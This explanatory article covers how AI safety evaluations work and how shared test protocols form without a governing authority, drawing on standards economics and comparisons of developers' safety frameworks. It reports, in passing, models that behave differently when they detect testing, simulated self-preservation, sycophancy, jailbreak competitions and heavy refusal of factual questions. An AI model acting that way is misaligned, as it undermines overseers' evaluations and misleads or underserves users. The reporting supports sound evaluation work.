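# How shared AI safety evaluation protocols emerge without a governing body

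## What is a safety evaluation protocol, and who could make one common?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. Most of these evaluations test large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluators mainly check whether a model could carry out cyberattacks or help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it might act in ways people cannot control.

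Companies act on the results. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI companies support, lists six developers with published safety frameworks in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a safety framework, a developer names the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without extra protections, and explains how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them.

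Developers, government institutes and outside evaluators test AI models in increasingly similar ways, although no authority has written a common test for developers to run. How similar their methods are depends on what counts as part of the test. Producing a published score involves more decisions than most readers would guess.

### From a question to a published score

An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model could help a beginner do laboratory work with a dangerous virus first has to decide what to measure. A model might recite facts about viruses perfectly and still be useless to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. If biologists think beginners are held back by a lack of practical skill, then a quiz on textbook facts has poor construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The evaluator therefore chooses questions about why experiments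 go wrong.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method. The Forum's report names two that developers commonly used in 2025. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and LAB-Bench covers practical biology research. The imagined benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions and an answer key. Its owners keep it private because a model trained on the questions would probably score higher than it would on new ones.

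People usually cite a result by the benchmark's name, but the benchmark is only one ingredient of the evaluation protocol. The protocol is the full set of procedures for the test: which items the evaluator uses, how the evaluator prompts and runs the model, and how the outputs turn into a reported score. (This is close to the definition in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that a group of government institutes published in July 2026.)

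The evaluator makes several of those choices before asking the model the first question. They can show four options and ask for a letter, or hide the options and ask for a written answer. They pick a version of the model and decide whether to leave on the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. They also set how much randomness goes into each answer, how much the model reasons first, and how long the output can run before the software cuts it off. The choice of cloud provider matters too, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

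Software called a harness then runs the test. It feeds the items to the model, records its responses and computes the score. Inspect and Moonshot are two widely available harnesses. If the evaluator also wants the model to search the scientific literature or run code, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it act as an agent by giving it tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. The scaffold is part of what is being tested, while the harness is part of the measuring instrument. Both are sometimes called harnesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the test.

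Suppose the first run gives 41%. The evaluator reads some of the answers, suspects that the model misunderstood the instructions, and so rewrites the prompt and allows more reasoning. This effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation. With too little of it, the test understates the danger. But if the evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, the prompt will end up fitted to those questions. The International Network's guidance therefore suggests using a handful of items for a first look and roughly 70–80% for tuning, and leaving 20–30% untouched until the end.

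With 200 questions, that could mean 4, 146 and 50. The published score would then rest on 50 questions. If the model gets 30 of them right, the score is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. (The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a bigger benchmark would ease the problem.)

A grader is the rule, program, person or AI model that decides which answers are right. For multiple choice, a short program can compare letters with the answer key, although it needs a parsing rule for replies like "probably C, but B is possible". Written answers need human experts or a second language model working from a rubric, which lists criteria for each level of quality. Anthropic's engineers say that code is fast and reproducible but can mark valid answers wrong when their form is unexpected, that AI graders can handle free text but vary from run to run and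 need checking against people, and that human experts are slow and expensive.

The score also depends on how evaluators combine repeated attempts, which they run because models often answer the same question differently each time. If a model gets each question right three times in four and has three attempts at each, its average score is 75%. It scores about 98% if one correct attempt is enough, and about 42% if all three must be correct. All three scores are legitimate. An evaluator worried about a patient attacker who can check the answers might want the 98% figure, and a company selling a customer-service agent would care more about the 42% figure.

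If the evaluator publishes a score of 60%, the reader still needs something to compare it with. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, human experts score 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the open model gpt-oss-120b scores about 41%. A reader who assumed 50% was a pass mark would misread both scores.

Readers also need to know the choices behind the number. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants helped shape, calls on evaluators to document the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. Any condition that affects the result but is missing from the protocol, such as a length limit or a parsing rule, is a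 hidden dependency.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The imagined test measures a capability, meaning something a model can do. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nothing pushes it toward a particular behavior, and safeguard tests measure whether its protections still work when someone tries to get around them.

The meaning of a model's answers depends on whether the evaluator is testing safeguards or capabilities. If the model refuses 180 of the 200 virus questions, the result is good for a safeguard test, but a capability test has failed because refusals reveal almost nothing about what the model knows. This is why the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* places tests of maximal capability before a developer adds its protections, and tests of the safeguards afterwards.

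Safeguard testing is usually adversarial. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the protections of 19 AI systems on the market. It also points out that in most safety testing, the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker gave up too early.

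Propensities are the least settled of the three. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists propensities ranging from discriminatory bias and made-up information to power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* tests only one, honesty, by looking for outputs that contradict what the model demonstrably knows. Propensities are also hard to test because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the independent evaluator Apollo Research saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend).

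### Standards, laws and the missing authority

A test procedure can become common in several ways. A de facto standard is a practice that most parties follow because others do, without any authority requiring it. A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards organisation adopts through a set process, and following it is generally voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. A de facto standard can later become a formal one, as Adobe's PDF format did when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2008 after years of widespread use. A legal requirement binds everyone the law covers, whether or not others comply.

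Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not specify which ones. A developer that follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the obligations that the standard covers. Until such a standard is available, developers can rely on the Code of Practice or show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

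The Code is more detailed than the Act, but it doesn't specify a procedure either. It calls for valid and reproducible results and for elicitation at least as good as the state of the art. It also lets a developer show that a new model is no riskier than an older one by comparing the two models' scores on "state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks" that the developer chooses.

"No governing body" here means that no body sets one binding test procedure for all developers. Many bodies advise, convene and publish, and the Commission can enforce the EU's rules. Proposals for a body with more authority circulated in 2026. The US standards agency NIST has the expertise to write a common test procedure, but its guidance is voluntary, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's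 next step, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), was a draft that helps organisations build their own evaluations in place of one-size-fits-all tests.

The main actors are these:

- Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the models, test them, and control most of what outsiders can see.
- Government AI institutes, among them the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST), test models and publish methods.
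- Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models from outside the companies, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with them.
- The Frontier Model Forum, whose members according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page are the six companies with safety frameworks named above, collects and publishes industry practice.
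- Formal standards organisations, such as ISO and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), write standards through committees and set procedures.
- Regulators, chiefly the European Commission so far, can demand evidence from developers and penalise those who break the law.

### Three levels of agreement

Convergence is growing similarity of practice, and people who say the field is converging may mean its principles, its tools or its exact procedures. Developers who agree on principles accept the same general duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Those who agree on tools use the same benchmark, harness or grader. Those who agree on exact procedures make all the same choices, from the test items to the calculation of scores, so two teams testing the same model should get the same result apart from chance.

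Developers who share a principle can still use different tests to apply it. For example, the Forum's report describes three ways to follow the principle that a developer should check for biological risk. A developer can show that its model scores below an older one already considered safe, test whether the model supplies a specific skill that beginners lack, or have beginners attempt a simulated version of the dangerous task with and without the model's help. These methods differ enormously in cost and in the strength of the evidence they produce. The Forum finds that capability assessments play a similar role in every company's framework, but that the companies' methods differ.

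The same thing happens with access for outside evaluators. The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish three levels of access, from querying a model with minimal background information and no view of its internals to inspecting those internals with comprehensive documentation. Developers offering either the lowest or the highest level could endorse the Code's wording.

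Evaluators who share tools can still follow different procedures. If the evaluator in the virus example had faced only eight choices with two options each, a single benchmark would allow 256 different protocols. Many of these would give nearly the same score. Those that differ enough to change the result are variants, and a single choice can create one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can shift by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test.

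Even "the same procedure" can mean two things. One evaluator might give every model an identical prompt. Another might spend equal effort finding the best prompt for each model, because a model's poor result on a prompt that doesn't suit it is weak evidence of what it could do. The International Network's guidance calls for the same scoring in both cases, but allows the prompts to differ when the aim is to measure what a model can do. Two teams could therefore agree on every test item and grading rule, use different prompts, and both be following good practice.

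## How can a standard arise when nobody has authority to set it?

Economists have worked on this question since the 1980s, mostly for products that have to fit together, such as modems, video cassettes and railway wagons. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four routes to compatibility. Firms can each adopt whatever they like and see whether the market settles on one design. They can negotiate in a standards organisation. They can follow someone powerful, such as a dominant firm, a big customer or a government. Or they can keep their different designs and use converters or support several designs at once, as a shop does when it accepts several brands of payment card.

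None of this would be difficult if firms only wanted a common standard. Usually they also want it to be their own.

### Two developers and two tests

Suppose developer A has built a test for dangerous capabilities and developer B has built a different one. If both use the same test, customers can compare their models directly, and outside experts only have to scrutinise one method. But each developer would prefer that both use its own test, because its staff already know how to run it. Say a shared test is worth 3 to the developer who built it and 2 to the other, and using different tests is worth 0 to each. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

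| | B uses test A | B uses test B |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses test A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses test B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both developers use test A, neither gains by switching alone, since B's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it explains how a standard can hold without anyone enforcing it. Both using test B is also a Nash equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which one the developers will reach.

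If the developers have to choose simultaneously without talking, neither can count on the other giving way. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each developer chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the two tests. If B picks its own test with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3(1 − q) from test A and 2q from test B. These are equal when q is 0.6. The same calculation applies to B, so each developer picks its own test 60% of the time.

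They therefore match with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. In another 36% of cases both insist on their own test, and in the last 16% both give way and each adopts the other's. Each developer's expected payoff is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by openly conceding. Matching becomes rarer when developers are more attached to their own tests. If sharing one's own test were worth 9 instead of 3, they would match only 30% of the time.

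Agreeing on a standard without an authority is much easier when everyone wants the same one. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get stuck with an inferior standard. Besen and Saloner (1988), in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, explain why this holds when firms choose one after another. The last firm will join if all the others have, so the second-to-last can safely join too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm.

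If firms are unsure what the others want, though, each may wait for another to move first, and a change they would all welcome may never start. Talking solves this if they agree, but if they don't, a firm that mildly dislikes the proposal has a reason to exaggerate its dislike, so talking can make the change less likely.

### Committees, market leaders and a mix of the two

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, compared three ways out of this kind of game.

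In a committee, firms negotiate before they commit. In each round, a firm can insist on its own proposal or concede, and the talks end when one side concedes. Economists call this a war of attrition. In the market version, firms don't negotiate. Each can commit irrevocably to its own design or wait, and if only one commits, the other follows. They risk committing at the same time and getting stuck with two standards. The hybrid is a committee whose members can leave and commit to their own designs.

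Farrell and Saloner found that a committee produces a common standard more often than the market but takes longer. The committee still performed better than the market after they accounted for the delay, and a hybrid of the two performed better than the committee.

The two-developer game reproduces this ranking. Suppose that each extra round takes a tenth off the value of agreement, that both developers follow the same strategy, and that if both concede at once they have to meet again. The equilibrium results are:

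| How the developers choose | Chance of one shared test | Average number of rounds | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous choice | 48% | 1 | 1.20 |
| Market leadership | 74% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Committee | 100% | 3.7 | 1.96 |
| Hybrid | 83% | 1.5 | 1.98 |
| Coin toss at the start | 100% | 1 | 2.50 |

In the pure committee, insisting risks only lost time, so a developer insists in 84% of rounds and the talks run long. In the hybrid, each developer goes ahead alone 34% of the time, which breaks most deadlocks early but creates a 17% chance that both go ahead alone and end up with different tests. With these numbers, the hybrid does slightly better overall because the benefit of saving time outweighs the harm from the extra splits.

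The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, works roughly this way. Its informal motto is "rough consensus and running code". Farrell and Simcoe take it to mean that firms should start building and experimenting before the committee has settled every detail, but wait for broad agreement before deploying.

The coin toss outperforms every other method in the table, although real committees rarely use one. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) point out in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* that the 1988 model assumes complete information, and that a random choice outperforms the committee when the two sides are symmetric. The committee in this model has nothing to find out, so arguing only wastes time.

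Farrell and Simcoe changed that assumption. In their model, only a proposal's sponsor knows its quality. Both sides benefit from a better standard, but the winner gets a larger share. If the shares are 3 and 2, a developer that knew both qualities would concede only to a test more than 1.5 times as good as its own. Since it doesn't know the quality of the rival test, it has to decide how long to hold out. Having a better proposal makes winning worth more but doesn't change the expected payoff from conceding. Sponsors of better proposals therefore hold out longer, and the better proposal wins.

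How long a committee takes to agree depends on the gap between the winner's and the loser's shares, which Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest. When the gap is close to zero, the committee finds the better proposal almost at once. When it is large, the backers of two good proposals can block each other for a long time, even though the proposals differ little in quality. A neutral party, such as a government agency with a deadline or a large customer, can then help by letting the argument run for a while and picking a winner at random, even if it knows nothing about the proposals.

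But a committee like this favors proposals whose backers are willing to wait, and the quality of a proposal is only one reason they might be. Small firms often need a common standard more urgently than large ones, so a large firm's proposal may win because the firm can hold out longer.

Real committees are slow. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991. Simcoe found that decisions at the IETF took longer as the internet became a commercial platform and firms had more money at stake. These findings are consistent with the war-of-attrition model, but they don't show that the hybrid works better than the committee in practice. Farrell and Simcoe say in their 2011 survey that there is little systematic evidence on how the different routes compare.

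Committees can matter even when they can't enforce anything. Rysman and Simcoe studied patents that firms had disclosed during standard-setting, and found that later patents cited them more often after a standards organisation endorsed the technology. Each firm can infer from an endorsement what the others are likely to do, which is most of what it needs to know in a coordination game.

### How a small lead can become permanent

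Most standards have many more than two potential users, who choose at different times. The economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model of this case in a 1989 article, following an earlier version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

Arthur imagines two technologies, A and B, and many adopters who arrive one at a time in random order and choose once. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Each adopter considers only what it would get today, which depends on its own taste and on how many have already chosen each technology.

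| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| **R-type** | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| **S-type** | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B. The a and b terms give the value of each technology when nobody else uses it, and r and s give the value that each earlier adopter adds for R-types and S-types. An R-type prefers A but chooses B when B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a_R − b_R) / r. An S-type prefers B but chooses A when A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S) / s.

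Suppose laboratories choose in turn between two tests, A and B. With no other users, a laboratory's preferred test is worth 10 to it and the other is worth 6. Each earlier adopter adds 1 to the value of the test it chose. After 17 choices, 11 laboratories have picked A and 6 have picked B. The next laboratory prefers B, but it would get 10 + 6 = 16 from B and 6 + 11 = 17 from A, so it picks A. That increases A's lead to 6, and every later laboratory picks A too, whichever test it prefers.

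A lead of 5 is enough to lock everyone in. At a lead of 4, the two payoffs are equal and laboratories stick with their favourite. Until one test is 5 ahead, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a running count of heads minus tails. This is a random walk, and its average time to reach a lead of a given size is the square of that size, so lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the first five arrivals all have the same taste, in which case lock-in takes only five adoptions. If the gap in taste were 9, the necessary lead would be 10 and the average wait would be 100 adoptions.

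In this example, an observer who knew every payoff could predict that one test would take over, but would have only a 50% chance of naming the right one. The odds change if one side is more stubborn. If fans of A have a gap of 4 and fans of B have a gap of 9, B needs a lead of 5 to take over while A needs a lead of 10, so B wins two times out of three.

Lock-in means that a standard persists because each user would be worse off switching alone, even if a better standard exists. Lock-in gets harder to undo as the standard's lead grows. When test A leads by 5, a payment slightly above 1 would persuade a laboratory that prefers B to choose B. When A leads by 25, the payment would have to exceed 21. Arthur concludes that once a technology is locked in, small subsidies fail, while a large one may simply move everyone to the other technology.

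All of this depends on increasing returns, meaning a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. Without them, R-types would always pick A, S-types would always pick B, and each technology's share would approach half. Shared tests plausibly have increasing returns, because every published score gives the next user something to compare with. But the thousandth score probably adds less than the tenth, and Arthur notes that two technologies can keep sharing the market if the benefits level off.

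Arthur's model also assumes an endless supply of adopters, while the Frontier Model Forum lists six developers. Six choices are usually too few for a random walk to reach the point where one option locks in. The model fits better if it also counts the academic groups, institutes and smaller companies that choose tests. A handful of large developers who watch each other closely are more like the players in the two-developer game, since each can expect its choice to influence the others.

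### Does the worse standard often win?

In the laboratory example neither test was better overall. Arthur's 1989 article also has a case in which one technology clearly is, and Puffert reproduces its payoffs in a survey of path dependence, the idea that outcomes can depend on past events as well as on present conditions. All adopters now have the same taste:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
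|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from A** | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| **Payoff from B** | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and picks A. The second compares slightly more than 10 with 4 and also picks A, as does everyone after that. If payoffs rise steadily between the columns, a hundred adopters of A get 1,495 in total, which is 390 less than the 1,885 they would have got by all adopting B, even though each made the best choice available.

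Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that such losses are much rarer than this suggests, because somebody stands to gain from preventing them. Suppose a company owns technology B and knows these payoffs. It would have to compensate the first adopter for a shortfall of 6, the next for slightly less, and so on until B has 20 users and is worth as much as an untried A. The subsidy would total about 63. Since the switch creates 390 in extra value, the company could pay the subsidy and recover the money from later users.

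Liebowitz and Margolis also separate three situations that they think other economists have conflated. Sometimes an arbitrary early choice persists but does no harm, like driving on the left. Sometimes people regret a choice later, although nobody could have known better at the time. And sometimes people knew of a better, feasible option and still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only this last case as a market failure. If switching would cost more than it gained, they consider it efficient to keep the existing standard, even if a better one can be imagined.

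Defenders of path dependence answer that this story assumes the company knows too much. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that Arthur's model applies when people have limited information. Adopters of a new technology don't know what is on the right-hand side of the table. Paul David, who did much of the early work on the subject, had already argued that a market may lock in before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. Puffert adds that people who study path dependence were never mainly interested in market failure, which helps explain why the two sides so often fail to address each other's arguments.

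Arthur also assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies, which seems to fit AI tests fairly well. A research group that gives its benchmark away can't subsidize early users and recover the money by charging later ones. A large developer or a government could still pay to get a better test started.

The historical evidence is weaker than its famous examples suggest. The best known is the QWERTY keyboard. In David's account, it won because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. Arthur repeated a report that the rival Dvorak keyboard was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis examined the experiments behind such claims and found them dubious. They cite ergonomic studies that found an advantage for Dvorak of at most 2%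 to 6%.

That greatly weakens the claim that QWERTY is a costly mistake, but it does much less to weaken David's explanation of how QWERTY won. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of the typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have taught people to use other keyboards, but didn't show that any manufacturer did so at the time.

Railways are a better example of a standard that lasted for reasons other than merit. More than half of the world's routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although most engineers have favoured something broader. George Stephenson, who built some of the first modern railways, had worked with that gauge on horse-drawn coal lines near Newcastle and kept using it. Later railways copied it because their trains had to run on their neighbours' tracks.

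Arthur thought the most common case was simpler than his model. People adopt a standard for good reasons, but by the time circumstances change, too much other equipment depends on it for them to switch. A safety test could easily become outdated this way, since the models it measures change so quickly. Liebowitz and Margolis would probably not call that a market failure, because nobody made a mistake at the start, but anyone relying on the test would still be getting poor information.

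Switching tests should be easier than relaying track, however, because a developer can often run the old and new tests on the same model and publish both scores, whereas running a railway on two gauges is expensive. Running a second test is a real burden when it needs human experts or weeks of work, but much less of one when it is a set of automatically graded questions.

### A safety test also judges the firms that choose it

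Nearly all of this theory concerns compatibility standards, which let products work together. Farrell and Simcoe estimate that these make up about 43% of American National Standards. Much of the rest covers safety and performance measurement, where the incentives can be quite different.

A kettle manufacturer wants a plug that fits the sockets in its customers' kitchens. If the industry picks a clumsy plug, manufacturers suffer along with everyone else, because their kettles become harder to sell. Manufacturers and customers therefore want roughly the same thing, even if each firm would prefer its own design.

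Besen and Saloner use weights and measures as their example of a standard that everybody wants but nobody has enough reason to produce. Each person gains too little to justify taking part, so they all leave the work to somebody else. Besen and Saloner expect such standards to need government involvement. A common AI safety test is somewhat similar, since much of its value goes to regulators, customers and people whom a dangerous model might harm.

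Some firms may not want to be compared. Besen and Saloner describe how IBM refused to accept the specifications for COBOL-60, a common programming language for business, because it would have exposed IBM to more competition. They call a dominant firm in this position a reluctant leader. A developer with an excellent reputation for safety might likewise see little to gain from a test that lets customers compare it with its rivals.

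Safety tests also differ from plugs in a way the two-developer game leaves out, because their results reflect on the developer. A bad result can delay a product or force the developer to pay for extra protections.

Suppose the choice is between a strict test and a lenient one. Sharing the strict test is worth 2 to each developer, sharing the lenient test is worth 3, and using different tests is worth 0. The developers' interests no longer conflict, so they could settle on the lenient test in one phone call, and neither would have any reason to switch. The public might have preferred the strict test but has no say in the choice. Quick and unanimous agreement among developers is therefore weak evidence that a test is good.

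Developers can't make the test as easy as they like, because a result helps them only if it convinces somebody. Farrell and Simcoe describe a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which the sponsor of a technology chooses the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade users to adopt it.

For example, suppose half of all models are safe. Both tests pass every safe model, but the strict test also passes 10% of unsafe ones and the lenient test passes 60%. A model that passes the strict test then has about a 91% chance of being safe, compared with about 63% for the lenient test. If customers or regulators require 80% confidence that a model is safe, a pass on the lenient test isn't enough, so developers have to use the strict one. If they require only 60%, developers will prefer the lenient test because it passes 80% of all models instead of 55%.

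A developer that is confident in its models may want the strict test anyway, to set itself apart from competitors who would fail it. But both pressures toward strictness work only if outsiders can tell the two tests apart. If they mistake the lenient test for the strict one, they will think a passing model is 91% likely to be safe when the real figure is 63%, and the developer will have no commercial reason to correct them.

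## What have AI developers agreed on without being told to?

AI developers agree fairly closely on what a safety policy should contain, but much less on how to test a model. Companies started publishing these policies before any law required them to. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more later joined them.

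### Twelve policies with a similar outline

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025 and identified nine common elements.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
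| Security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new protections | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Eliciting the model's full capabilities during tests | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, had four.

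The three elements that every developer included would fit almost any large company's risk policy. Elements specific to testing are less common, and elicitation is the rarest. Without a commitment to elicitation, a low score from a company's tests is hard to interpret.

The policies also tend to cover the same dangers. By METR's count, eleven of the twelve include biological or chemical weapons, and eleven include cyberattacks. Only six include AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include large-scale manipulation, which most of the others leave out.

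Twelve similar outlines are weaker evidence than twelve independent judgements would be, because METR had suggested the format and each later company could read the earlier policies before writing its own. Lawmakers then built on the same format. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for measurable tiers of risk. Both leave developers to define their own thresholds.

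### One danger, several thresholds

Those thresholds differ even when the companies have the same danger in mind. METR quotes the wording for biological and related weapons, and five of the definitions compare as follows:

| Developer and threshold | Who receives the help | What the model has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it |
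| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Someone with a science education, or an expert | Meaningful help with a known threat for the first, or with a novel one for the expert |
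| G42, biological threats | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Help to develop a biological weapon, for example through detailed advice |

(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

A model could cross some of these thresholds but not others. Suppose it helps a science graduate make a known toxin but not release it. That seems to meet OpenAI's definition, which covers creating a threat, but perhaps not Anthropic's, which also mentions deployment. The two companies could therefore run the same test, get the same scores and still reach different decisions.

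The baseline matters at least as much. If, for example, 5% of beginners completed a simulated task with the tools of 2021, 24% with AI models already on the market, and 25% with a new model, the new model would add 20 percentage points over the older baseline but only 1 point over the newer one. If every developer compared its new model with those already on the market, each could release a slightly more dangerous model than the last without ever finding that its own model had made much difference.

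Companies also disagree about whether a threshold should be a number. METR singles out xAI and the coding company Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Magic's policy calls for a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scores 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. xAI's policy sets a maximum rate of dishonest answers on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because it wants flexibility while understanding of AI risk is still developing.

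A fixed number is easier for outsiders to check and harder for a company to reinterpret when a product is due. But a limit of 50% means little unless the developer also fixes the prompt, the grader and the number of attempts. The limit can also become obsolete, because a programming benchmark that separated weak models from strong ones in 2024 may barely distinguish new models once they all score above 90%.

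### How much do the policies commit companies to?

METR's table shows only whether an element is present, so a vague promise can count as much as a precise one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the same twelve companies in much finer detail, scoring each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

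The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, a figure called the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

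The peer ceiling is useful for measuring convergence. If all twelve companies had made the same commitments, the ceiling would equal the median. If one company had been ahead of the others on everything, the ceiling would equal the top company's score, 34%. The actual ceiling is 20 points higher, so different companies must be strong in different areas. Their documents cover similar topics but make quite different commitments.

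METR found some form of oversight in all twelve policies, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve a zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers warn could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

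These percentages depend on a demanding standard. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped write the risk-management framework behind the criteria, and it's debatable how closely a young industry's risk management should resemble that of nuclear power. The scores also cover what companies published, which may be more or less than what they do, so a company with excellent unpublished procedures would score badly. Even so, outsiders can only hold a company to commitments it has published, and the assessment of those is persuasive.

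### A committee that doesn't have to choose

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place for developers to settle these differences. Its mandates include identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards. It draws on its member companies' technical expertise for this work, so its guidance on evaluations comes largely from the companies it is meant for.

The Forum presents its report on capability assessments as a snapshot of emerging practice. The report explains the main methods and what each can establish, but leaves each company to choose its own benchmarks, set thresholds and decide what to do when a model crosses one. The Forum lists "standardized evaluations" among the things it hopes research will make possible.

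This makes the Forum unlike the committees in Farrell and Saloner's model, where talks end only when one side gives up its proposal. Forum members don't have to concede anything, so they can publish quickly, but they don't produce a common test. They can still learn from one another, and a smaller developer can copy a method instead of inventing one. Readers may mistake what the members do for what works, but the members may all use a method because it is cheap or because the first company happened to publish it.

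### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests.

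Anthropic mostly placed the models in simulated situations and looked for bad behaviour, such as helping with misuse or acting to preserve themselves. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear.

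OpenAI tested whether the models followed a developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, whether they resisted attempts to bypass their protections, and how often they made things up. The Claude models were very good at following instructions but less resistant to attack than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of the questions but also got more of them wrong.

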